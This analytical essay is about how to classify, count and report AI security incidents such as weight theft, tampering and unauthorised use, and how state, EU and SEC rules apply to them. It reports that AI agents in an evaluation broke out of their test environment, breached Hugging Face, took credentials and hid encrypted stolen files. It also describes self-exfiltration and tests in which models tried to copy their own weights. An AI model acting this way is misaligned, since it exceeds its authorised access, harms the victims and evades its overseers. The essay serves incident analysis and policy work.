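Norwell's customers can't work out what to do from a notice that Tern was "hacked", because the right response depends on what the intruder did. If someone stole Tern, customers can keep using it, because Norwell's own copy hasn't changed. If someone altered Tern, customers should stop using it until Norwell restores a clean checkpoint, and should check any code the altered model wrote for them. If someone only used Tern with a stolen key, the key's owner needs a new one and other customers don't need to do anything.

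The harms also last for different lengths of time. Unauthorised use ends when Norwell cancels the key, tampering ends when somebody finds and repairs it, which may take years, and a theft has no end date. An average of these durations would therefore have little meaning as a measure of how long a typical hack lasts.

Totals can mislead because they count every incident equally, however serious. Suppose a country recorded 40 hacked models last year and 80 this year. The extra 40 might all be cases of stolen keys that left some customers with large bills, or they might include the theft of a leading model's weights, which may have given somebody a dangerous capability that no one can take back.

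### The case for one broad category

A single break-in often lets an intruder do all of these things. In the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's technical report, the agents went from running code in one part of a server system to having administrative access across several clusters (groups of linked servers) in under 13 hours. An intruder with that much control can often choose whether to copy files, change them or leave them alone. Someone who wants to know how well AI companies keep intruders out should arguably count the break-in regardless of the intruder's aim.

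The facts are also unclear at first. At Hugging Face, the agents had scrambled much of their traffic. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary by an Italian technology company, reports that a plain search of the logs recovered only a quarter of the secrets that investigators found after reproducing the scrambling key. A company that must choose between "access" and "theft" in the first week may well choose wrongly, and Fireworks AI had to revise its first notice.

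Narrow categories also let a victim report only what did not happen. Norwell could announce, perhaps truthfully, that nobody stole Tern's weights, even though an intruder had been able to change them for a month. Dubach made a related point about Hugging Face: a finding that no unauthorised software package shipped does not mean that the intruder lacked write access. The agents did have write access, and Hugging Face disclosed this in its timeline, but a less forthcoming company could have reported only the finding about packages.

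These are good objections to making a company choose one narrow label, but weaker objections to having the labels. If the facts are unclear, the company can answer "undetermined", much as VERIS allows "Potentially". If selective denials are the problem, the company can answer separately for every effect, which would make any silence about tampering obvious. The argument from shared entry justifies one total for all break-ins, but the finer counts can be kept alongside it.

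### One incident with several effects

A workable compromise is to record each connected intrusion once and answer yes, no or undetermined for each of the four effects. VERIS comes close to this, but the list of effects and the counting rules used here extend its method to model weights. None of VERIS, ATLAS or NIST prescribes them.

Four hypothetical intrusions happen at different companies. In A, someone uses a model with a stolen key. In B, someone reaches a model's weights and copies them out. In C, someone does the same and also plants a backdoor. In D, someone reaches the weights, and complete logs show that they neither copied nor changed anything.

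| Intrusion | Unauthorised use | Weight access | Weight theft | Tampering | Effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | No | No | 1 |
| B | No | Yes | Yes | No | 2 |
| C | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| D | No | Yes | No | No | 1 |
| Total | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 7 |

There are four incidents, seven effects and two thefts. All three numbers are correct, but reporting "seven hacks" would be misleading, because companies suffered only four break-ins.

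Recording only the worst effect would give each of the four incidents a single label, but someone would have to decide whether the theft or the backdoor in C was worse. If they chose the theft, the statistics would omit the only case of tampering, which is the effect people are most likely to overlook anyway.

The table also makes it possible to calculate useful rates. Two of the three intrusions that reached weights ended in theft. This is a meaningful rate, although three cases are too few to tell us much about intrusions in general. Dividing the two thefts by the seven effects gives 29 per cent, but that figure has no sensible interpretation because B and C are each counted more than once in the denominator.

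Now suppose D's network logs are missing. D's entry for theft changes from "no" to "undetermined", and the total becomes two confirmed thefts and one possible theft. If a copy of D's model turns up online a year later, the entry changes to "yes" and the total becomes three confirmed thefts, while the number of incidents stays at four. Someone who had filed D under "access, not theft" would instead have to move it to another category, and people who had quoted the old total might never notice.

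Weight access is worth recording in B and C because theft and tampering don't always involve it. Carlini and colleagues obtained real weights through an interface, without reaching any stored file. Someone who poisons public web pages can tamper with a model without entering the developer's network. In either case, an investigator who assumed that access had occurred would look for a break-in that never happened.

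The method leaves some decisions to judgement, such as where an incident ends and how to count the theft of several models at once. If the intruder in B comes back a week later through the same hidden account, it makes sense to treat both visits as one incident. Fireworks AI's two October breaches are better counted as two, because the intruders got in by different routes, unless investigators find that one breach depended on the other. If a thief takes five models at once, that is one incident with one theft, but the entry should list all five so that readers can count the stolen models.

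The total number of effects is the least useful of the three figures because it depends on how finely people divide the effects. Splitting tampering into changed weights and poisoned data, for example, would raise the total. Totals from different years are comparable only if they use the same list of effects. The numbers of incidents and thefts are more robust, though they still depend on how people define an incident or a theft.

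### What happened at Hugging Face

The intrusion at Hugging Face is a hard test of the method, because it affected many systems and both Hugging Face and OpenAI published detailed accounts. It began with ExploitGym, a test in which AI agents, meaning models that can run commands and use tools, try to break into software. OpenAI ran the test with some safeguards switched off to measure what its models could do. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed on an improvised message board during the intrusion.

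The agents found a way from their test environment to the internet. They guessed that Hugging Face might host the solutions, and got in by using passwords that users had accidentally exposed online together with flaws in Hugging Face's systems. Redwood Research, which investigated with the evaluation organisation METR, estimated that there were roughly 1,200 agents. It is still reasonable to count the intrusion at Hugging Face as one incident, because the agents shared credentials and methods and built on one another's work.

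The intrusion also affected other organisations. The agents took over a test application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud service, and used it as a base. Modal said its platform was not compromised. In an update to its first statement, OpenAI (2026) counted four accounts on four outside services that the agents used during the incident. The agents also attacked OpenAI's research systems, but OpenAI said those attacks did not contribute to the breach of Hugging Face. Under Spitler's rule, each victim would get its own linked record. The rest of this count concerns Hugging Face.

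| Asset | What the agents reached or took | What they changed | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production servers | Ran code on 41 dataset workers and gained full control of at least one server | Started new privileged programs in connected clusters | OpenAI |
| Credentials | Took keys for cloud services, the private network, code and staff messaging | Used stolen keys to create new access tokens | OpenAI, noze |
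| Source code | Downloaded four private repositories | Modified one private repository, without a merge or release | OpenAI |
| Internal database | Read some of it | No writes found | noze |
| Customer datasets | Accessed five, apparently linked to the tests | No evidence of tampering with public datasets | Schneier, Hugging Face |
| Hosted models | None reported affected | No evidence of tampering with public models | Schneier, Hugging Face |

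The agents almost certainly took data out as well as viewing it. OpenAI describes one agent that downloaded a 16-megabyte private archive from a related test called CyberGym, encrypted it, split it into five parts and uploaded them to a public dataset. Another downloaded a 731-megabyte private file. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI also sells, copied some private rows into a public dataset. This was theft of data, but the data were test materials, not a model's weights.

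The accounts of what happened to the source code don't quite agree. According to noze, Hugging Face found no unauthorised commits (saved changes to code), branches or workflow changes. OpenAI wrote that the agents modified a private repository, opened a draft request to merge the change, and set off an automatic process that sent a signal over the network. The request was closed and its branch deleted before the change could reach any product. noze also mentions the agents opening such a request, so its summary may be too broad. Dubach's wording, that Hugging Face found no unauthorised change that *shipped*, resolves most of the conflict. An investigator should record that the agents changed the code but the change never reached users, because "no changes" would be wrong and "tampered with Hugging Face's software" would suggest something much worse.

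Public datasets raise a similar difficulty. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with them in July, but OpenAI's August report describes agents that repurposed a public dataset repository to store private data. If the agents created that repository themselves, they tampered with nobody's data. If it belonged to a user whose password they had found, they altered that user's repository. This would count as tampering with a model only if the changed data were used to train one.

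According to Hugging Face's timeline, which Schneier quotes, no customer-facing models were affected. noze adds that the company's published software packages matched their expected hashes, but that check doesn't independently verify the model files. Hugging Face's finding also doesn't establish how many private models the agents could have opened with their credentials. They may not have tried to open any, since they were looking for test solutions.

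The Hugging Face breach, which an AI model carried out, is one serious incident, but on the evidence so far it had none of the four effects on a hosted model. Adding it to the example above would raise the number of break-ins to five and leave the totals at seven effects and two thefts. It should therefore count towards how often outsiders break into AI companies, but not towards how often someone hacks an AI model.

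### Self-exfiltration and the identity of the intruder

When Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, it did not know which model was responsible or who was running it. It had already gone to the police, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that the intruders were its own models. This identified who was responsible but did not change which datasets the agents had accessed or which passwords they had taken.

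This is why the intruder's identity belongs in a separate field from the effect. If Hugging Face had needed to choose between "criminal breach", "state espionage" and "rogue AI", it couldn't have classified the incident on 16 July. With separate fields, it could enter the known effects and list the intruder as unknown. VERIS already has a separate field for the intruder, with the options external, internal, partner and unknown. None of these is specific to AI, so whoever fills in the record would also need to note that the intruder was a model and name whoever was running it. The intruder's category can also differ between linked records. The agents were outsiders to Hugging Face but closer to insiders for OpenAI, because OpenAI had started them and given them access to its systems.

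Self-exfiltration occurs when a model copies its own weights out of its developer's control without permission. The effect is weight theft, and the intruder is the model. For example, Tern might be working as a coding agent inside Norwell, find a key to the checkpoint storage, and upload its own weight files to a rented server. This might be more troubling if Tern also started the copy running, since there might be no person in charge of it.

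Self-exfiltration is quite different from what happened in July, though people sometimes use "escaped" for both. OpenAI's agents got commands and requests out of their test environment, but the models that produced them ran on OpenAI's hardware. OpenAI could stop them by stopping the test, and on 25 July it shut down all training and use of the research model that had carried out most of the activity. By contrast, switching off Tern at Norwell would not affect a copy on a rented server. The same distinction applies to the unintended actions Claude took on outside websites, which Anthropic disclosed in October 2026.

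Some cases are less clear-cut. If Tern copies its weights to another server inside Norwell, Norwell can still delete the copy, so this is weight access without theft, as it would be if an employee left a copy on an office laptop. If Tern uses a stolen key to start more sessions of itself through Norwell's ordinary service, that is unauthorised use. If an outsider tricks Tern into uploading its weights, the theft has two intruders, the person who planned it and the model that carried it out. Calling that self-exfiltration without mentioning the person would be misleading.

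A model's failed attempts to steal weights belong in a separate count from completed thefts. In tests that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published in December 2024, some models tried to copy what they took to be their own weights to another server. The files were fake, so no theft occurred, but the tests are evidence about what models may attempt.

The intruder's identity matters a good deal for blame. Schneier asked why prosecutors weren't charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and compared the breach to the Morris worm, a program that graduate student Robert Morris released in 1988 as an experiment and that spread much further than he expected. The courts upheld his conviction because he had intended to access other people's computers, even if he had not intended the damage. OpenAI says no human directed its agents' actions, and Hugging Face's chief executive,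 Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. A prosecutor would have to show that some person intended the access, and a model's own apparent intentions would probably not be enough. If a criminal had given the same agents the same task and told them to attack Hugging Face, the stolen files would be the same, but intent would be much easier to prove.

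## Deciding what must be reported

Once Norwell has worked out what an intruder did, it has to decide whom it must tell, which is a separate question from whether the intruder committed a crime. Whom it must tell depends on where it does business, how much computing it used to train Tern, and whether its shares are publicly traded. Suppose that Norwell is a large listed company that sells Tern in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union, and that Tern is big enough to fall under the AI laws of all four.

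If someone stole Tern and nobody was physically harmed, none of the three state laws would require Norwell to report the theft, although all three mention the theft of weights. The EU's code of practice would require a report within five days.

### California's SB 53

California's law has been in force since January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, which are those that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations, or have started to. They must report any "critical safety incident". AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the enacted text in a database of AI laws, gives four kinds:

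- "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of" a frontier model's weights, but only if someone dies or suffers a bodily injury as a result;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

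A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The risk counts only if the model would contribute by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control.

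The law's wording on weights matches weight access, tampering and weight theft quite closely. All three are subject to the same condition, so an investigator gains nothing under this law by telling them apart. The list doesn't include unauthorised use.

Norwell has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. Suppose someone steals Tern in March 2027. In October, a criminal uses the copy to attack a hospital's computers, and a patient dies as a result. Norwell learns the following February that the attacker used Tern. On a plain reading, the 15 days start in February, because until then Norwell didn't know the theft had led to a death. The state would learn of the theft almost a year after it happened, and might never learn of it if Norwell didn't discover the connection.

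Norwell must also warn the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. But a theft becomes a critical safety incident only after somebody has died or been injured. If Norwell found out that a thief was using Tern to prepare an attack, the text would arguably not require a warning, though Norwell would presumably call the police anyway.

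A theft without an injury might still qualify if Tern exfiltrated itself. That could count as both theft and evading control, and the Act's definition of property includes intangible property. Norwell would then have to decide whether it had suffered more than $1 billion of damage or loss. This would be hard to show, since Norwell would still have the original weights, and the Act excludes any fall in the value of a company's shares.

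The duty to protect weights has no such condition. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. It must cover, among other things, how the company secures "unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". So Norwell must tell the public how it tries to prevent theft, but it doesn't have to report a theft to anyone.

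The protection duty covers modification and transfer but not access. The Act also doesn't define "unreleased". If the word means weights Norwell has not published, it covers every version of Tern. If it means models Norwell has not launched, it leaves out the version customers use.

Norwell could still face a penalty for breaking its own framework, even if it doesn't have to report the theft. If it had promised that two people would approve every copy of the weights, and the thief succeeded because nobody followed that rule, Norwell failed to comply with the framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. Norwell may stay silent about the theft, but it may not make materially false or misleading statements about how it follows the framework. A smaller frontier developer has the same duty to report incidents, but the penalty clause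 applies only to large frontier developers.

SB 53's section on whistleblowers contains another, wider definition of a critical safety incident. It covers the weights of any foundation model, however much computing went into it, and includes damage to or loss of property as well as injury. The section uses this definition only to determine which employees the law protects, namely those responsible for managing the risk of such incidents. These employees can safely tell the Attorney General about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the Act. An employee who reported a theft would need reasonable grounds for believing it involved such a danger or violation.

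The injury condition was a late concession. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025, lists changes that narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", including one that limited certain kinds of critical safety incident to those that actually result in harm. Governor Newsom had vetoed a much more demanding bill, SB 1047, in 2024.

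### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature started with a broader rule. The RAISE Act, as passed in 2025, required reports of "safety incidents" within 72 hours. The earlier text from the New York State Senate lists six incidents involving weights: theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release, unauthorised access and escape. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, a law firm's summary, adds that the bill covered unauthorised use of a frontier model and critical failures of controls, including controls on who can modify it.

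None of these required an injury, but each had to provide "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", which could be disputed. If someone stole a version of Tern that was no more capable than models anyone could download, Norwell might argue that the risk had not increased. But theft of a leading model would probably have qualified straight away.

The legislature then replaced this text through the New York State Senate's *S.8828* (2026), which uses California's definition word for word, including its requirement of death or bodily injury. The new text drops "inadvertent release" and "unauthorised use". It mentions modification of weights directly, which the old list did not, but only covers modification that results in such harm. Governor Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act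 for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

New York kept its shorter deadline, so Norwell must report within 72 hours of determining that a critical safety incident has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. The report goes to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The office can also consider additional reporting requirements if they would help safety and transparency. It might require reports of thefts that injure nobody, though a developer could object that the legislature had just removed that requirement.

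Illinois followed the same template with SB 315, which Governor Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law, officially the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers the same four kinds of incident. Developers must report an incident to both the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General within 72 hours of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that one has occurred.

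Illinois started with the injury condition instead of cutting down a longer list. The Illinois General Assembly's forerunner bill (2026), introduced in February, included the condition and a 15-day deadline. *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed in May, shortened the deadline to 72 hours and left the condition unchanged. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the result as a common state-level model for regulating frontier developers. Any state that copies this model will also adopt the injury condition unless its legislators remove it.

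The Illinois law does add another way for a theft to come to light. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year to check, among other things, whether they comply with their own frameworks. An auditor who examined Norwell's protections for weights might well discover that they had failed. Norwell would have to publish the auditor's report, but could redact details to protect its cybersecurity or trade secrets.

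### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to report serious incidents without undue delay. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations. That is a tenth of the threshold in the state laws, so the EU rules cover more models. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) covers the same models and is voluntary. Companies can sign it to show how they meet this duty and others.

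The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious damage to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A silent theft of weights does not obviously fit any of these categories. The code fills this gap by adding serious cybersecurity breaches, expressly including the exfiltration of weights, whether by an outsider or by the model itself.

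BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, another law firm's summary, gives the two shortest deadlines as two days for disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The code allows ten days for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Initial reports go to the EU's AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. The company then updates its report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving it. These updates suit weight theft because investigators often can't tell in the first week whether a copy of the weights left the company's systems.

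But the code doesn't define how bad a breach must be to count as "serious". Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions the code leaves unanswered. Exfiltration clearly counts, but it's harder to say whether a breach does when an intruder reached Tern's weights and may have left without them.

The EU's rules on protecting models cover more kinds of event than its rules on reporting, much as California's do. Recital 115 of the EU AI Act asks providers to consider accidental leaks, unauthorised releases, unauthorised access and theft when they secure a model. The code's security commitment is similar in scope, but exempts a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. The exemption makes sense if the aim is to keep dangerous abilities from people who would misuse them, because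 a thief could already download a more capable model.

### The SEC's rule for listed companies

Since December 2023, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has required listed companies to disclose material cybersecurity incidents in a public filing, under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K. A company must file within four business days of deciding that an incident is material, and it must make that decision without unreasonable delay after discovering the incident. Because the SEC regulates the sale of shares, the rule protects investors rather than people whom a stolen model might harm.

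The SEC defines a cybersecurity incident as an unauthorised occurrence on a company's information systems that jeopardises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of those systems or the information in them. This definition covers all four events at Norwell. Because the information only has to be jeopardised, an event can count without proof that anyone copied it. The definition also includes systems that a company uses but does not own, so a break-in at Norwell's cloud provider can count.

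The materiality requirement excludes most incidents. Information is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The theft of Tern's weights would probably pass this test because Tern is Norwell's main product. A much bigger company might reasonably decide that its investors wouldn't care about the theft of an old model, even a dangerous one.

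The filing must describe the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its likely effect on the company. It can leave out technical details that would hinder the response. The US Attorney General can delay publication if publishing the filing would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety, a risk that is quite plausible when a foreign state has stolen a leading model.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | Is harm required? |
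|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Weight access, modification or exfiltration that results in death or bodily injury | 15 days from discovery | Office of Emergency Services | Yes |
| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Yes |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | 72 hours from a reasonable belief | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | Yes |
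| EU code | A serious cybersecurity breach, including exfiltration of weights | 5 days from awareness | AI Office; national authorities where applicable | No |
| SEC rule | A cybersecurity incident that is material to investors | 4 business days from deciding it is material | The public | No injury, but it must matter to investors |

The three state laws also cover the other kinds of critical safety incident, but those rarely fit an outsider's attack on weights.

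### Four events under every rule

Norwell has four security incidents in one year. In February, an intruder copies Tern to a server abroad, and nobody knows what happened to the copy. In May, Norwell finds through a hash check that someone has planted a backdoor in the next version of Tern, and restores a clean checkpoint before release. In August, a group of outsiders guesses the address of a restricted version and uses it for two weeks to build websites. In November, Norwell discovers that an intruder spent six hours in an account that could read and decrypt the weights, and that the network logs for those hours are missing.

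The last column shows how New York's bill, which the legislature later replaced, would have treated these events. Entries with "probably" or "possibly" are interpretations, because no court or regulator has ruled on cases like these.

| Event | SB 53, RAISE Act and SB 315 | EU code | SEC rule | New York's 2025 bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent theft | No | Yes | Probably | Probably |
| Backdoor found before release | No | Possibly | Probably not | Possibly |
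| Outsiders using a restricted model | No | Probably not | Probably not | Possibly |
| Weight access, no proof of copying | No | Possibly | Possibly | Probably |

The state laws exclude the theft, the backdoor and the weight access because nobody died or was injured. The outsiders' use of the restricted version would fall outside the weights category even if someone had died or been injured, because they never reached the weights. If they had used Tern to cause a catastrophe, it might have counted as harm from a catastrophic risk.

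Under the EU code, whether Norwell must report the backdoor depends on whether the breach was serious. Norwell could argue that it wasn't, because no customer received the altered model. A regulator could answer that a breach that lets an intruder rewrite a leading model is serious, no matter who catches it. The code's commitments cover a model's entire life, so Norwell isn't exempt just because it hadn't released this version. The November intrusion raises a similar question, but a more urgent one, because without the missing logs Norwell can't rule out a theft that it would have to report.

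Under the SEC rule, the backdoor and the outsiders' use are both cybersecurity incidents. Norwell would probably decide that neither was material, unless repairing the model delayed an important launch or the company lost a large contract because of the outsiders' access. The November intrusion is harder to judge, because an investor might well want to know that there is a fair chance somebody has a copy of the company's main product.

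A private American company that trains a frontier model and does no business in Europe would not have to report any of the four events under these rules. It may have other duties, such as telling people if an intruder took their personal data or notifying customers under a contract. It might also share the information voluntarily. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement among members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. They agreed to exchange information on threats involving unauthorised access to frontier models or manipulation of them. It is unclear how much they have used the agreement, and it doesn't give the public any information.

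### Was the Hugging Face breach reportable?

The Hugging Face intrusion was an early test of SB 53. The legal researchers Arnold and Llerena concluded in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026) that OpenAI was arguably not required to report it. Nobody had died or been injured, so the only reporting category left was the one on deceptive models.

That category has several conditions, and Arnold and Llerena had doubts about each. OpenAI's agents got around restrictions and used stolen information to complete a test, which could be deception. But they may just have been using every available means to solve the task, and it wasn't publicly known in July whether they had tried to hide their actions. The agents were taking part in an evaluation, though not one designed to elicit an attack on a real company. The hardest condition to meet was that the incident demonstrate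 materially increased catastrophic risk. The damage was limited, and Arnold and Llerena thought it fell far short of mass injury or a billion dollars in losses.

OpenAI later published evidence relevant to the deception question, including evidence that agents encrypted files and hid them in public datasets. But the Act requires deception against the developer, and hiding stolen files from Hugging Face is different from deceiving OpenAI.

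The EU code might fit better, because it counts cyberattacks as serious cybersecurity breaches whether or not the model deceived anybody. Most of what the public knows came from detailed accounts that OpenAI and Hugging Face chose to publish. Arnold and Llerena observed that companies that volunteer such information get more scrutiny than those that keep quiet.

Even a mandatory report would have contained very little. SB 53 requires the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The form has no field for how the intruder got in or which effects investigators have ruled out, so a developer could complete it without saying whether the intruder had taken a copy of the weights.

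### OpenAI's 2023 breach

An earlier breach at OpenAI shows what can happen when nobody has to report. In July 2024, Cade Metz reported in The New York Times that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems in early 2023 and taken details about the design of the company's technology from an online forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models, and so stole research ideas but not weights.

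OpenAI's executives told employees about the breach at a meeting in April 2023 and informed the board. They decided not to make it public because the hacker had not stolen information about customers or partners. They also believed that the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government, so they saw no threat to national security and did not inform the FBI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then an employee, wrote to the board after the breach to argue that OpenAI was not doing enough to keep foreign governments from stealing its secrets. The public found out about the breach more than a year later, from people who spoke to a reporter.

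OpenAI's reasoning was fairly conventional for the time. Laws on data breaches mostly protect people whose personal information leaks, and none had leaked here. The rules on AI incidents weren't in force yet, and OpenAI wasn't a publicly traded company.

Today's rules might not have made much difference. The state laws would not cover the breach, since it involved neither weights nor an injury. OpenAI would have a stronger reason to report under the EU code, but could question whether stealing a discussion counts as a serious breach related to a model. If OpenAI had been a listed company, it would have had to decide whether investors would consider the stolen ideas important. Its executives evidently thought the breach important enough to discuss with the whole staff.

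The case also shows why a company's own judgement is an unreliable way to decide what to report. OpenAI's decision depended partly on a belief about who the hacker was, and such beliefs are often wrong early in an investigation. A confidential report to a government agency would have let someone with other intelligence check that belief.

### What the public statistics could show

All three states will publish yearly figures on critical safety incidents. California's first report is due on 1 January 2027, New York's on 1 January 2028 and Illinois's by 1 January 2029. Each will contain anonymised and aggregated information, and officials must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Reports of individual incidents are exempt from public-records laws.

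These figures could show whether developers are reporting deaths and injuries connected with their models, and perhaps whether the number is rising. If officials separate the four kinds of incident, readers could also learn how many involved weights. The laws don't require officials to separate access, modification and exfiltration, and officials may be reluctant to, because there are so few frontier developers that a detailed entry could identify the company.

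The figures can't show how often people steal weights. Suppose thieves copy frontier models from six developers in 2028, and only one theft leads to an injury that the developer traces to its model. That developer does business in all three states, so it reports the theft to each. The other five have no duty to report. Somebody who adds up the states' figures would count three thefts instead of six. Because the reports are anonymous, a reader can't easily tell that all three describe the same theft.

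The figures would also greatly exaggerate how dangerous theft is. Only thefts that cause a death or an injury qualify, so the statistics would show harm in every case. In the example, one theft in six hurt somebody. To estimate the risk from a stolen model, researchers would need to count the harmless thefts as well.

A report of zero would be just as easy to misread. It would mean that officials had reviewed no qualifying incidents since their previous report, but newspapers might describe it as "no AI models hacked". Thefts could still have gone undetected, caused no injury, or caused an injury that nobody connected with the stolen model. Because the states count incidents when officials review them, a theft from 2027 may first appear in the figures for 2029.

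SEC filings name the company, anyone can search them, and readers can tell when two filings describe the same incident. But they leave out private companies and anything a listed company considers immaterial. Reports under the EU code should include silent thefts, which makes them the most useful for counting incidents, but the code does not require the AI Office to publish them. Anyone forecasting whether a developer will disclose a theft therefore has to estimate the chance of theft and the chance of disclosure separately.

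### Should a report require harm?

A harm threshold keeps the number of reports manageable by excluding trivial incidents. If Norwell sets the wrong permissions on a folder and an employee from another team opens a checkpoint by mistake, that is "unauthorized access" to weights on a literal reading. Without a threshold, Norwell would have 72 hours to report it in two states. Officials who received hundreds of such reports might overlook a serious one, and Norwell's security staff would spend their time filling in forms.

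Another reason for caution is that a state agency collecting reports of every intrusion at every AI developer would hold a list of weaknesses that spies would like to read. A company may also be reluctant to investigate thoroughly if it must report everything it finds and those reports could be used against it in court. Politics was a further reason in California, where the broader bill had failed before the narrower one became law, and supporters could reasonably prefer a weak reporting duty to none.

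Arnold and Llerena, by contrast, argued that the government would know about an incident with mass casualties anyway, so a law that requires reporting only after one produces little new information. In their view, developers should have to report model theft and loss of control even when nobody has been harmed. They also objected to making developers establish that an incident demonstrates increased risk before reporting it, because officials collect reports to find out whether it does.

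This objection is particularly strong for stolen weights. The owner can't recall the copy, so the time to act is before anyone uses it. Officials who knew about a theft could warn likely targets, look for the copy, and help other developers block the same method of theft. By the time somebody has died, it is too late for most of these steps. The developer also can't easily tell whether the condition has been met, because it can't see what the thief does with the copy.

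The arguments about cost and secrecy are weaker than they seem, because the state forms are short and the reports are already confidential. Arnold and Llerena suggested that a company in the middle of an emergency could send a simple notice and provide details afterwards, and that less urgent incidents could go into periodic reports. They thought light requirements like these could cover a wide range of incidents, with more burdensome requirements applying to narrower categories.

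Two bills in the US House of Representatives would remove the injury condition at federal level. *The FRONTIER Act* uses the state laws' wording on weights but omits "that results in death or bodily injury". It would cover all thefts, but also the employee who opened the wrong folder. Representative Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would give developers seven days to report to the Secretary of Commerce. It covers unauthorised access to weights, theft, attempted theft with a credible prospect of success, and a model's own attempts to send weights out. It also covers some near misses, where only luck prevented serious harm. If a power cut had stopped February's thief halfway through copying Tern, for example, Norwell might still have to report the attempt.

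Moran's bill also addresses the fear of lawsuits. Nobody could use a report as evidence in a case against the developer that submitted it, or as a basis for regulating that developer, though officials could still punish a failure to report. But even this bill doesn't clearly distinguish a serious intrusion from a permission set by mistake. A better test than injury would be whether an outsider could have obtained usable weights or changed a model that people rely on. Norwell could answer that within days from its account permissions, encryption records and logs. It would then report the theft, the backdoor and the November intrusion, but not the employee's mistake.

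## Writing and settling a forecast about a breach

The writer of a forecasting question has to decide in advance what counts as a breach. New York's legislature could rewrite its reporting rule after passing it, but a question writer has less freedom to make changes once people have put probabilities on the original wording.

A forecasting question usually has a short title and longer resolution criteria, the rules for settling it as yes or no. The websites Metaculus and Manifold host several questions about stolen weights. Metaculus combines the probabilities people submit, while Manifold users bet play money called mana and the market price serves as the probability.

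### Three forecasts about stolen weights

The Metaculus question *Will the model weights of any AI system developed by a frontier...* covers both theft and leaks. The median of its six forecasts was 65 per cent in December 2024. Manifold user AdamK's market on whether a leading developer will announce a theft stood at 41 per cent in May 2026. Hamish Low's Manifold market, *Will a Russian actor be publicly attributed with stealing weights from a...*, stood at 50 per cent in December 2025.

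| | Metaculus | AdamK's market | Low's market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect | Weights stolen or leaked | Weights stolen | Weights stolen |
| Culprit | Anyone | Anyone | A Russian actor |
| Deadline | Before 2030 | Before 2027 | Before 2030 |
| Forecast | 65% | 41% | 50% |
| People forecasting | 6 | 36 | 3 |

These numbers describe different events, so they don't contradict each other. They are also weak evidence about those events, because so few people were forecasting. On AdamK's market, a bot that estimated the chance at 18 per cent moved the price from 43.3 to 39.6 per cent with a single bet of 78 mana. Apparently the same bot had bet 62 mana earlier, when the price was about 54 per cent and its own estimate was about 25. Its estimate was far below the price both times, but it staked very little, so the price may reflect how much play money a few accounts chose to spend more than what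 traders believed.

Low's market is even thinner, with three traders and 107 mana. Manifold markets often start at 50 per cent, so this one may not have moved far.

### Which effect, and whose model?

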